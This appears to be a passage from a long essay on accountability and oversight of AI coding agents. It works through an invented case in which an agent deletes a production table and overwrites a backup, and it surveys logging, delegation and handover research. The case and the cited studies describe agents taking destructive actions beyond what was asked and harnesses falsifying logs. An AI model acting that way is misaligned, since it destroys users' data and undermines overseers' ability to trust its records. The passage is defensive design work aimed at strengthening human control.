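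Handovers from one person to another are probably the hardest to log. If Lee sits down at Dana's computer, or they share an account, the tool cannot detect the change. Vehicle recorders largely avoid this problem because people rarely change drivers on a motorway. With a coding tool, Lee would need to identify themselves and accept the session. Until then, the record should still name Dana, much as the British Act treats someone as the user-in-charge until another person takes over.

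## How a log can be verified

A handover record can help settle a dispute only if people have reason to trust it. After the loss of the backup, Dana, her employer and the vendor could each benefit from a different version of events, and at least one of them controls the log. Anyone relying on it would need to know whether any entries are altered or missing, whether the named person or agent took each action, and whether they had the authority to take it. Engineers have fairly good ways to check all of these, but no comparable way to check whether a person understood what they were accepting.

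### Altered entries

Most methods for detecting altered entries rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Changing even one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the previous entry's code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' use of tools and computes each code from the previous code and the entry's number and contents.

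Here is a chain of three entries from the invented example. The codes are also invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:41, permission prompts return | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:42, Dana approves a deletion, automatic mode resumes | 5c1e | 93ab |
| 3 | 14:50, Lee takes over the session | 93ab | e07d |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the mode change and removes "automatic mode resumes" from entry 2. The contents now give a different code, say 41f8. If the administrator leaves 93ab in place, that code doesn't match the contents of entry 2. If they replace it with 41f8, the new code doesn't match the previous code recorded in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 as well changes that entry's own code, so the chain no longer ends in e07d.

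This exposes the change only if somebody else knows the chain should end in e07d. An administrator can recompute a whole chain in moments. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, acknowledges that its own chain can't detect such a recomputation. The administrator could also cut off entry 3 without detection, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The remedy for both is to give the latest code and the number of entries to someone the administrator doesn't control.

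Entries in a public append-only log can be verified. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the example of Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log combines its entries' codes in pairs and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single code covers the whole log. Someone who has that code can check one entry among a million with about 20 other codes. A company could publish the single code and keep the entries private.

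The company has to publish the code before anyone has a reason to alter the log. If it publishes at midnight each day, an administrator has nine hours after the backup disappears to rewrite that afternoon's entries.

### Missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false or incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the "harness", the software that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log. The researchers added a hash chain to one coding tool's log and made the tool falsify its entries. In 14 runs the tool left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

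Entries can also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 runs had this or a similar omission, though their logs looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by comparing the log with a separate ledger, kept outside the harness, that recorded the messages between the harness and the model. They looked for anything missing from the log and treated anything that appeared only in the log as suspect. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In a separate test, groups of three people who had only the log decided by majority vote. They identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

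The runs covered only 14 tasks in an environment the researchers controlled, and a deployed agent may be able to reach a database in ways that no ledger records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Suppose Dana's company claims that a person approved every deletion the agent made in March. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support. If the approval log is complete, one deletion without an approval disproves the claim. But the agent's own log, however well sealed, can never prove the claim, because the log would look the same if the agent had made one more deletion and left it out. An auditor with only that log should report that the claim is undecidable.

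In the database example, the database server's own log would probably include the deletion, whatever the agent's log contained. The mode change is harder to confirm because it happened inside the coding tool, and there may be no second record of it, even though it affects responsibility for everything that followed.

### Who acted

A digital signature can show which private key was used to sign a log entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since it was signed, but not who used the private key. In one of Zhao's examples, a mail server recorded four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account.

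Separate identities for agents would remove some of this uncertainty. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, warns that services often log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. It recommends credentials that name both the agent and the user it is acting for. The entry for the overwritten backup would then show that the agent was acting for Dana. It would still name Dana if nobody had issued a new credential when Lee took over at 14:50, so a company would need to update these credentials at each shift change.

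An agent that can use Dana's key could also forge her approval. One safeguard is to send the approval request to a separate device. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard in which the agent asks an identity service for a credential. The service sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues the credential only after the user approves, so the agent never handles the approval.

Software companies already use signed records to trace how a program was built. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of the required steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, so a checker can detect a file that changed between steps. SLSA defines levels of assurance for the build process and a format for describing where a program came from. Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with short-lived certificates tied to an account such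 as an email address, and records the signatures in a public log.

These tools could help show that a company deployed the same code that passed its tests. Farrag and Saber point out that the tools establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

### Who had authority

A valid signature on a command doesn't show that the signer was allowed to give it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed "delegation token" to show that permission. Dana would first sign in with an identity service and register the agent there. She would then sign a token that refers to both their identities, states what the agent may do, and specifies when the permission expires or how to check whether she has withdrawn it. The database would check the token's signature, expiry and scope before carrying out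 a command.

Suppose Dana's approval at 14:42 had created a token that was valid for five minutes and only allowed the deletion of one named table. The database would still have deleted the production table, because she had approved that deletion. But the agent could not have used the token to overwrite the backup at 14:55. If it had no other access to the backup, the data would have survived.

A user's click in the agent's own interface is weaker evidence of authority. Zhao describes an agent that sent an email after its chat window logged the user's confirmation, although the company's authorisation server had no matching permission. The user may have wanted to send the email, but it broke the company's policy, which required that permission. A draft internet standard from September 2026 likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". That draft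 replaced Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026).

Delegation becomes harder to verify when an agent passes work to subagents. Some tokens let the holder make a copy with fewer permissions without contacting the issuer, so a subagent might receive permission to read a table but not to delete it. South describes withdrawing such permissions as a largely unsolved problem. If Dana cancels the first agent's token, copies further down the chain may keep working. Capping how many times an agent can use each token limits the damage. *AI Identity* reports that no standard format exists yet for recording a chain of delegation.

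Somebody also has to choose the right scope. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe the limits in ordinary language, a model could translate them into precise rules, and the user could check the result. This is easier than writing the rules by hand, but a user who approves commands without reading them could also approve an overly broad token without reading it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop a subagent's permissions from growing, but choosing the scope may still depend on a model.

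### Combining the checks

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines several of these methods. An agent proposes an action, and a gateway allows or refuses it under a "contract" that states what the agent may do and for how long. Only one component has the credentials to make lasting changes, and before each change it must wait for a separate recorder to seal an entry. If nobody leaks those credentials, the agent can't make a lasting change without leaving a record. A checker can confirm that each change had a valid permission, that refused actions had no effect, and that the entries are intact. It also checks that the record of the agent's inputs and settings is consistent, so that someone can replay the run.

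Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one computer. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which made a very short task 66% slower but a batch of 50 parallel tasks only 4% slower. A typical record of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes, though storing everything the agent had read could make it ten or a hundred times larger.

In 10,000 trials of each kind, the checker rejected every run in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or tampered with the record. Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company developing the system, say this confirms that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, because the tests did not include an attacker who could forge signatures. They also stress that the proof covers only compliance with the contract. If the contract allowed the agent to delete whatever Dana approved, the proof would still be valid after the production table was lost.

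Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure how well anyone could audit an agent:

| Property | What an auditor measures | A test from the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of necessary details for each | Can the auditor tell which backup the agent overwrote? |
| Lifecycle coverage | The share of phases in the log, including approvals, retries and handoffs | Is there an entry for the return to automatic mode? |
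| Policy checkability | The share of rules that the log can show the agent followed or broke | Can the auditor tell whether the prompt named the database, as a rule might require? |
| Responsibility attribution | The share of actions with a full chain from user to tool | Does the chain for the lost backup include the change from Dana to Lee? |
| Evidence integrity | A level from 0 to 3: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed | Could an administrator have edited an entry unnoticed? |

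Policy checkability is probably the most useful of these, because it shows that even a huge log can lack the information needed to answer a simple question. If the tool never stores the text of its prompts, an auditor can't check a rule about what users must see, even with a million logged approvals.

To calculate what share of an agent's actions the log contains, an auditor has to know about the missing actions, which normally requires a second record. Dai and colleagues' test of a hash chain also suggests that a log could reach the top integrity level and still be false.

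Nian and colleagues built a tool that checks each action before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. In their tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. Language models often take seconds to respond, so this delay is a poor reason not to keep better records. The tool blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. However, it captured only part of the chain of responsibility, and the researchers have not yet fully audited a real system. They also don't say what scores are good enough.

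### Whether the person understood

With all these protections in place, an investigator could show that Dana approved the deletion at 14:42 and had the authority to do so. According to Zhao, however, even complete records cannot establish what an approver understood. An investigator can only infer that from other evidence.

The time spent on a decision is the easiest evidence to collect. Reading a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds at about 240 words a minute, so if Dana spent only four seconds on one, she probably didn't read all of it. An investigator can learn much less from a longer time, because she could have spent a minute answering a message in another window. Making everyone wait 30 seconds before approving would lengthen the recorded times whether or not people used the wait to read. Response times also let a manager see when somebody slowed down, took a break or had a bad day.

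Questions can be better evidence. If Lee had asked which mode the agent was in, the question would have shown that Lee knew the mode mattered. McIntosh and colleagues studied code review in three open-source projects and found that parts of the projects had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little, for instance by approving changes without discussion. Farrag and Saber, who cite this work, also cite a study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects, so a comment doesn't show that the reviewer was looking for serious mistakes. Experts may also need to ask fewer questions. People would probably ask more trivial questions if managers started counting them, and might avoid questions that made them look ignorant if managers also read them.

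A written reason is most informative when it could turn out to be wrong. "Looks good" gives an investigator almost nothing to check, and a language model can write a more impressive version in seconds. If Lee had instead written "the agent will ask before it overwrites anything", an investigator could compare that belief with the tool's settings. However, honest workers would then create evidence against themselves, and it would be safer to write something vague.

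Planted test cases are the most direct method, because the company already knows the right answer. Airport screeners, for example, see false images of weapons among their X-rays, and Anthropic's study of dangerous commands used the same idea. However, a company can learn little about one person from a few tests, because someone who catches 80% of dangerous commands still has a 33% chance of catching all five in a short test. The results also reflect the person's general habits and can't show what they understood when they approved a particular command.

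Planting tests in real work also has drawbacks. People may resent the deception, or learn to recognise the tests and pay attention only to those. An engineer who mistakes a real command for a test might approve it. A company can reduce these problems by telling people that tests will occur, making sure that no planted command can run, and reporting results for the team as a whole. If most of the team misses the same kind of command, the prompt or the workload is a more likely cause than individual carelessness.

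### Logs as a tool for blame

Workers have good reason to worry about detailed logs. Even a log that includes every prompt in full won't record the meeting where the vendor decided that one approval should restore automatic mode. More logging could strengthen the case against the person closest to the incident without adding much evidence about anyone else. South also warns that the traceability needed for audits could let someone build a detailed profile of a user's behaviour across many services. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require organisations to minimise personal data, but don't resolve the conflict.

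Keeping fewer records wouldn't necessarily protect workers, though, because Dana may need a copy of the prompt to defend herself. Workers need some control over who can read the log and what for.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts each event's contents by default and lets the operator disclose single events. An investigator could then see the entries for the disputed 14 minutes without reading the rest of Dana's week. A company could also require a second person's consent to open the records, and log who opens them. For any independent record, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim, and limiting access and storage time.

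Rules for erasing old log entries can make a log less fair. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps a record of each decision and its outcome, so the chain remains valid. In Dana's case, the text of the prompt could be erased while the proof that she approved the deletion remained. The prompt might excuse her, so it should be kept at least as long as the record of her approval. Giving her a copy of the prompt would also help, because the code that remains in the log could show that her copy was genuine.

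Companies can also restrict what they use the records for. US aviation rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, although that restriction applies only to the regulator. An employer could similarly rule out using response times to rank or discipline engineers, except when someone knowingly disables a safeguard. Some careless people would escape punishment, but engineers would have less reason to leave a prompt open for 30 seconds just to look thorough. Because an employer can abandon its promise after an expensive accident, the restriction would be more credible if it were written into a contract or collective agreement and someone outside the engineers' management controlled access to the records.

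## How responsibility can be made clear to the people who hold it

Even a complete and trustworthy log would have come too late to save the backup. Dana and Lee needed some of its information while they worked, such as which mode the agent was in and what each approval allowed. Designers can provide this information in several ways, though most of the evidence for these methods comes from cockpits and hospitals.

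### Showing the mode and announcing changes

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show the current mode, the system's behavior and goals in that mode, and what will make it switch to another. A status bar that reads "auto" shows only the current mode. Dana would have learned more from a line such as "Automatic mode is paused and will resume when you approve an action."

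A constant display helps someone who looks at it, but people can easily miss a change in it. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Aaron Sklar tested this with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. When the automation changed what it was doing, a third of the instructors saw only a visual indication, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. Those with only the visual indication noticed 83% of the changes, and the others noticed nearly all. The vibration also usually made instructors respond about a second sooner.

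Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, adds that vibration helped most when the pilots were busiest and did not distract them from flying or spotting other traffic. The position of the vibration on the wrist indicated which of two changes had occurred, and pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases.

Each group had only seven instructors, and they knew that noticing changes was part of the task. A developer reading email while an agent works would probably miss more. The instructors also sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm for something else. Sarter and another colleague tried lights at the edge of the pilots' vision, which worked better than the standard display, but pilots still missed many changes. Such lights are harder to notice against a moving background of a similar colour, which could be a problem in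 a coding tool where text scrolls constantly.

Knowing why control is changing also seems to help people. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of automated vehicles for people with disabilities, cites research in which drivers took over well and felt less burdened when the car displayed or announced its status and the reason for the takeover. So at 14:41 Dana's tool should have listed the three actions it had just blocked. If the list had shown the agent trying to do something she hadn't asked for, she would have had good reason to read the next prompt carefully.

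A display can also prepare people before control changes. The simulated car in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) communicates with the driver through lights, voice messages and text, and its screen rates how well the car senses its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. A driver who sees "poor" can start watching more closely before anything goes wrong.

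### Prompts that show scope and reversibility

A better prompt at 14:42 would have shown which database the table was in, how much data it held, whether anyone could restore it, and what else the approval would change. Dana could then have checked the command in seconds instead of looking all this up.

Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues on why people accept wrong answers from AI. Participants checked more when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Explanations helped when they made checking easier or the consequences clearer. The word "production" would therefore probably have helped Dana more than a paragraph from the agent about why the deletion was sensible.

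But that word helps only someone who reads it, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted commands even though the text made the danger clear. A tool should probably save its most demanding prompts for actions that nobody can undo, perhaps by making the user type the name of the database. Users who had to type it for every command would soon do so as automatically as they click.

Status messages can mislead people too. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traces six attempts to build classroom apps with a tool that lets educators describe an app in ordinary language. One brief called for critical dialogue about originality and AI use, but the tool produced flashcards. The app still scored 95 on an automated package and security check with a pass mark of 60. Kadir and colleagues propose that each status label state what the check covered and what nobody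 has verified, such as whether the app matches the brief.

They studied stored records, so they can't tell whether users noticed the problem or whether better labels would have helped. Few studies have directly tested interfaces for supervising agents. Jarmak notes that nearly all the monograph's evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the older findings still apply.

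### Summaries for the person taking over

The evidence from hospitals is much stronger. I-PASS is a method for handing over patients when doctors change shifts. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis step, the incoming doctor restates the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals before and after the wards adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and cases of preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after.

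Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the wards had started treating easier cases. But the study had no separate comparison group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation and a campaign to keep it going, so the study can't show how much the summary or the restatement contributed.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers the programme's extension to 32 hospitals. The share of handovers that the receiver restated well rose from 31% to 83%, and doctors in training reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. This evidence is weaker because the doctors reported the harm themselves and several researchers had a financial interest in a company that teaches I-PASS.

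*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) found that handovers stayed better for 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Those outcomes may depend more on the surgery than on the handover.

A similar summary for Lee at 14:50 would have covered how much damage the agent could do, what it had done so far, what it would do next and when to stop it. The tool should fill in the mode, the commands and the databases they affected, because Dana would have passed on her own mistakes if she had filled them in herself. She should add what the work is for and anything that worries her.

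Filling in part of the form automatically would also make people more likely to use it. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the most evident limitation of I-PASS is the difficulty of keeping up compliance, and cites a study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

Lee should then restate the situation, for example by saying, "The agent is in automatic mode and will overwrite the backup next. I'm watching it." Pilots' spoken exchange confirms who has control. A restatement also shows what the receiver expects to happen, so that somebody can correct it if it's wrong. The tool must not be able to fill in the restatement itself. In the records that Kadir and colleagues examined, entries labelled "clarification answered" contained answers the system had produced.

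### A six-field contract for each transition

Kadir and colleagues also propose a contract for each point where work passes from one stage to the next. It has six fields, and they have neither built nor tested it. Here is how someone might fill it in for the flashcard app and for Dana's approval:

| Field | Flashcard app | Dana's approval at 14:42 |
|---|---|---|
| Original commitment | Critical dialogue about originality | Clean up the database according to the plan |
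| Change made | The dialogue became flashcards | The agent can act without asking again |
| Responsible model, template, rule or reviewer | Probably the step that classed the app as "retrieval practice" | The tool's rule that an approval restores automatic mode |
| Evidence for the new status, and its scope | The app passed a package and security check, which did not cover the match with the brief | Dana approved one deletion, which did not cover later actions |
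| Way to repair or challenge it | Reject the flashcards and restore the dialogue | Return to permission prompts |
| Consequence for later steps | The app goes to a reviewer with the mismatch marked | The agent can overwrite the backup unless somebody stops it |

The handover record proposed earlier mostly helps investigators. This contract would also help Dana at the time, because it would give her a way to object and a warning about what comes next.

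The six-field record has no field for whether anyone accepted the change. It lets a model or a rule count as "responsible", so that field should also name the person who maintains the model or rule. Six fields for every small step would also be too much to read. Kadir and colleagues recognise that frequent confirmations interrupt people and rare ones make mistakes harder to fix, but they don't settle when to ask for confirmation.

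### Checking that the named person has control

Someone can know that they are responsible and still be unable to act. Jarmak therefore proposes that, before naming anyone as accountable, a company list what that person can authorise, alter, stop or reverse, and confirm that they have the authority, information, tools and time to do so. The company should test this with the person's own account, because an administrator's demonstration may succeed where an ordinary engineer's attempt would fail.

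At 14:50 Lee had the authority and tools to stop the agent, but not the information and probably not the time. If the prompt named the production database, Dana had everything she needed at 14:42 to refuse the deletion. She lacked the information to control the agent's later actions.

The check can also expose documented controls that don't work in practice. One of Jarmak's approval queues failed such a test because scripts could bypass it when components were missing. Jarmak recommends breaking each part of an approval step in a contained environment, then confirming that a rejected action doesn't run by any route.

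Jarmak acknowledges that no strong evidence supports the check, but cites some evidence of the problem it addresses. Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required.

### Testing a team against four properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. The last column of this table gives a possible test of each for Dana's team, partly adapted from Jarmak's audits:

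| Property | What it requires | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral limits | The team defines where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can, and the agent stays within those limits | In a copy of the system, give the agent a task that would overwrite a backup, and see whether anything stops it |
| Compatible understanding | People and agents have matching pictures of the task, each other's abilities and who is in control | Pause a session, ask the engineer what the agent can do next without asking, and compare the answer with the settings |
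| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | Ask the on-call engineer to stop an agent using their own account, and time it |
| Links to responsible people | People know they are responsible when they make a morally significant decision, and others can trace any outcome back to such decisions | Pick an old change, find out who decided on it, and ask whether they knew they would have to answer for it |

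The links have to let investigators trace an outcome to the person responsible, and let that person see their responsibility beforehand. An investigator might use a good log to trace the lost backup to the person who wrote the vendor's rule about automatic mode, but that person also needed to know, when writing the rule, that they were responsible.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree. In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. They set no passing threshold, so a team can use the tests to find its worst weakness or to see whether it has improved since last year, but not to certify itself.

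Interviews are an easy way to start. Jarmak suggests asking operators, reviewers and owners to name who could have stopped a particular action, then comparing their answers. If two people each name the other, the team has found a gap in responsibility without waiting for an accident to reveal it.

### The database example with these measures

The measures would have helped to different degrees in the invented example:

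| Time | Measure | Error it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 14:41 | The tool announces that prompts are back and lists the blocked actions | Dana treats the next prompt as routine |
| 14:42 | The prompt shows that the table is in production and hard to restore | Dana approves the deletion |
| 14:42 | The tool asks separately whether to resume automatic mode | Dana changes the mode without knowing |
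| 14:50 | The agent pauses until Lee has read and restated a summary | Lee takes over without knowing the mode or the next step |
| 14:55 | The agent must ask before it overwrites a backup | The agent destroys the only recent copy |

The separate question about automatic mode would have been more dependable at 14:42 than the clearer prompt, although Dana could still have answered it without thinking. The clearer prompt would have worked only if she had read it more carefully than she read the original.

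At 14:50 the pause may matter more than the summary, because it would have given Lee time to read the session while the backup still existed. A summary from the tool's own records would also have shown that the deleted table was the production one, so Lee might have restored it.

### The cost of more notices

Each new notice can make people pay less attention to the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer gets ten notices a day, two of them important, and reads 60% of all notices. On average, the engineer reads 1.2 important notices a day. If the company adds 30 more notices a day, including two important ones, and the engineer starts reading only 20%, that average falls to 0.8, even though there are now twice as many important notices.

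The timing of notices also involves a trade-off. Sarter describes a study by McFarlane in which immediate interruptions got prompt attention but caused more errors in the work they interrupted. When people could choose when to respond, they worked more accurately on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. A coding tool, unlike an aircraft, can avoid much of that risk by keeping the agent paused until the user is ready.

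A banner reading "Responsible: Lee" would settle who should be watching and might prompt Lee to ask about the mode. But it would give Lee no more information or time, and it would make Lee easier to blame after the accident. The company should therefore run the control check before it displays an owner's name.

### More control or less responsibility

Jarmak says that when someone fails the check, the company can either give that person what they lack or move the responsibility to someone who already has what was missing.

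If the person responsible lacks information or time, it is usually better to provide it than to move the responsibility to someone with more power. A mode display and a short pause are easy to add, and Lee is at the keyboard when the agent is about to do damage, while a manager with far more power may be in a meeting.

Giving people more authority also adds risk. If every on-call engineer could change the production database to reverse an agent's mistakes, each could also make worse ones, and so could any agent working with their permissions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that final authority is not enough without the ability to use it, giving the example of a manager who has the last word on hiring but merely signs off on an AI's recommendations.

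Moving responsibility makes more sense when the decisive choice came earlier. Whoever manages the backups can protect them from every agent at once, and the vendor can change its rule for every customer. But the responsibility may move only on paper. A manager who can't change the tool or the backups is no better placed than Lee, and a vendor may refuse to accept the responsibility at all. If all the responsibility moves upwards, the person watching the agent may stop feeling obliged to watch.

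The company can use different remedies for different parts of the job. It could make Lee responsible for keeping the agent paused until Lee understands what it is doing, and make the backup manager responsible for ensuring that one backup survives an agent's mistake. Lee could have carried out the first duty at 14:50 with a pause button and a decent summary, and the manager could have carried out the second months earlier.
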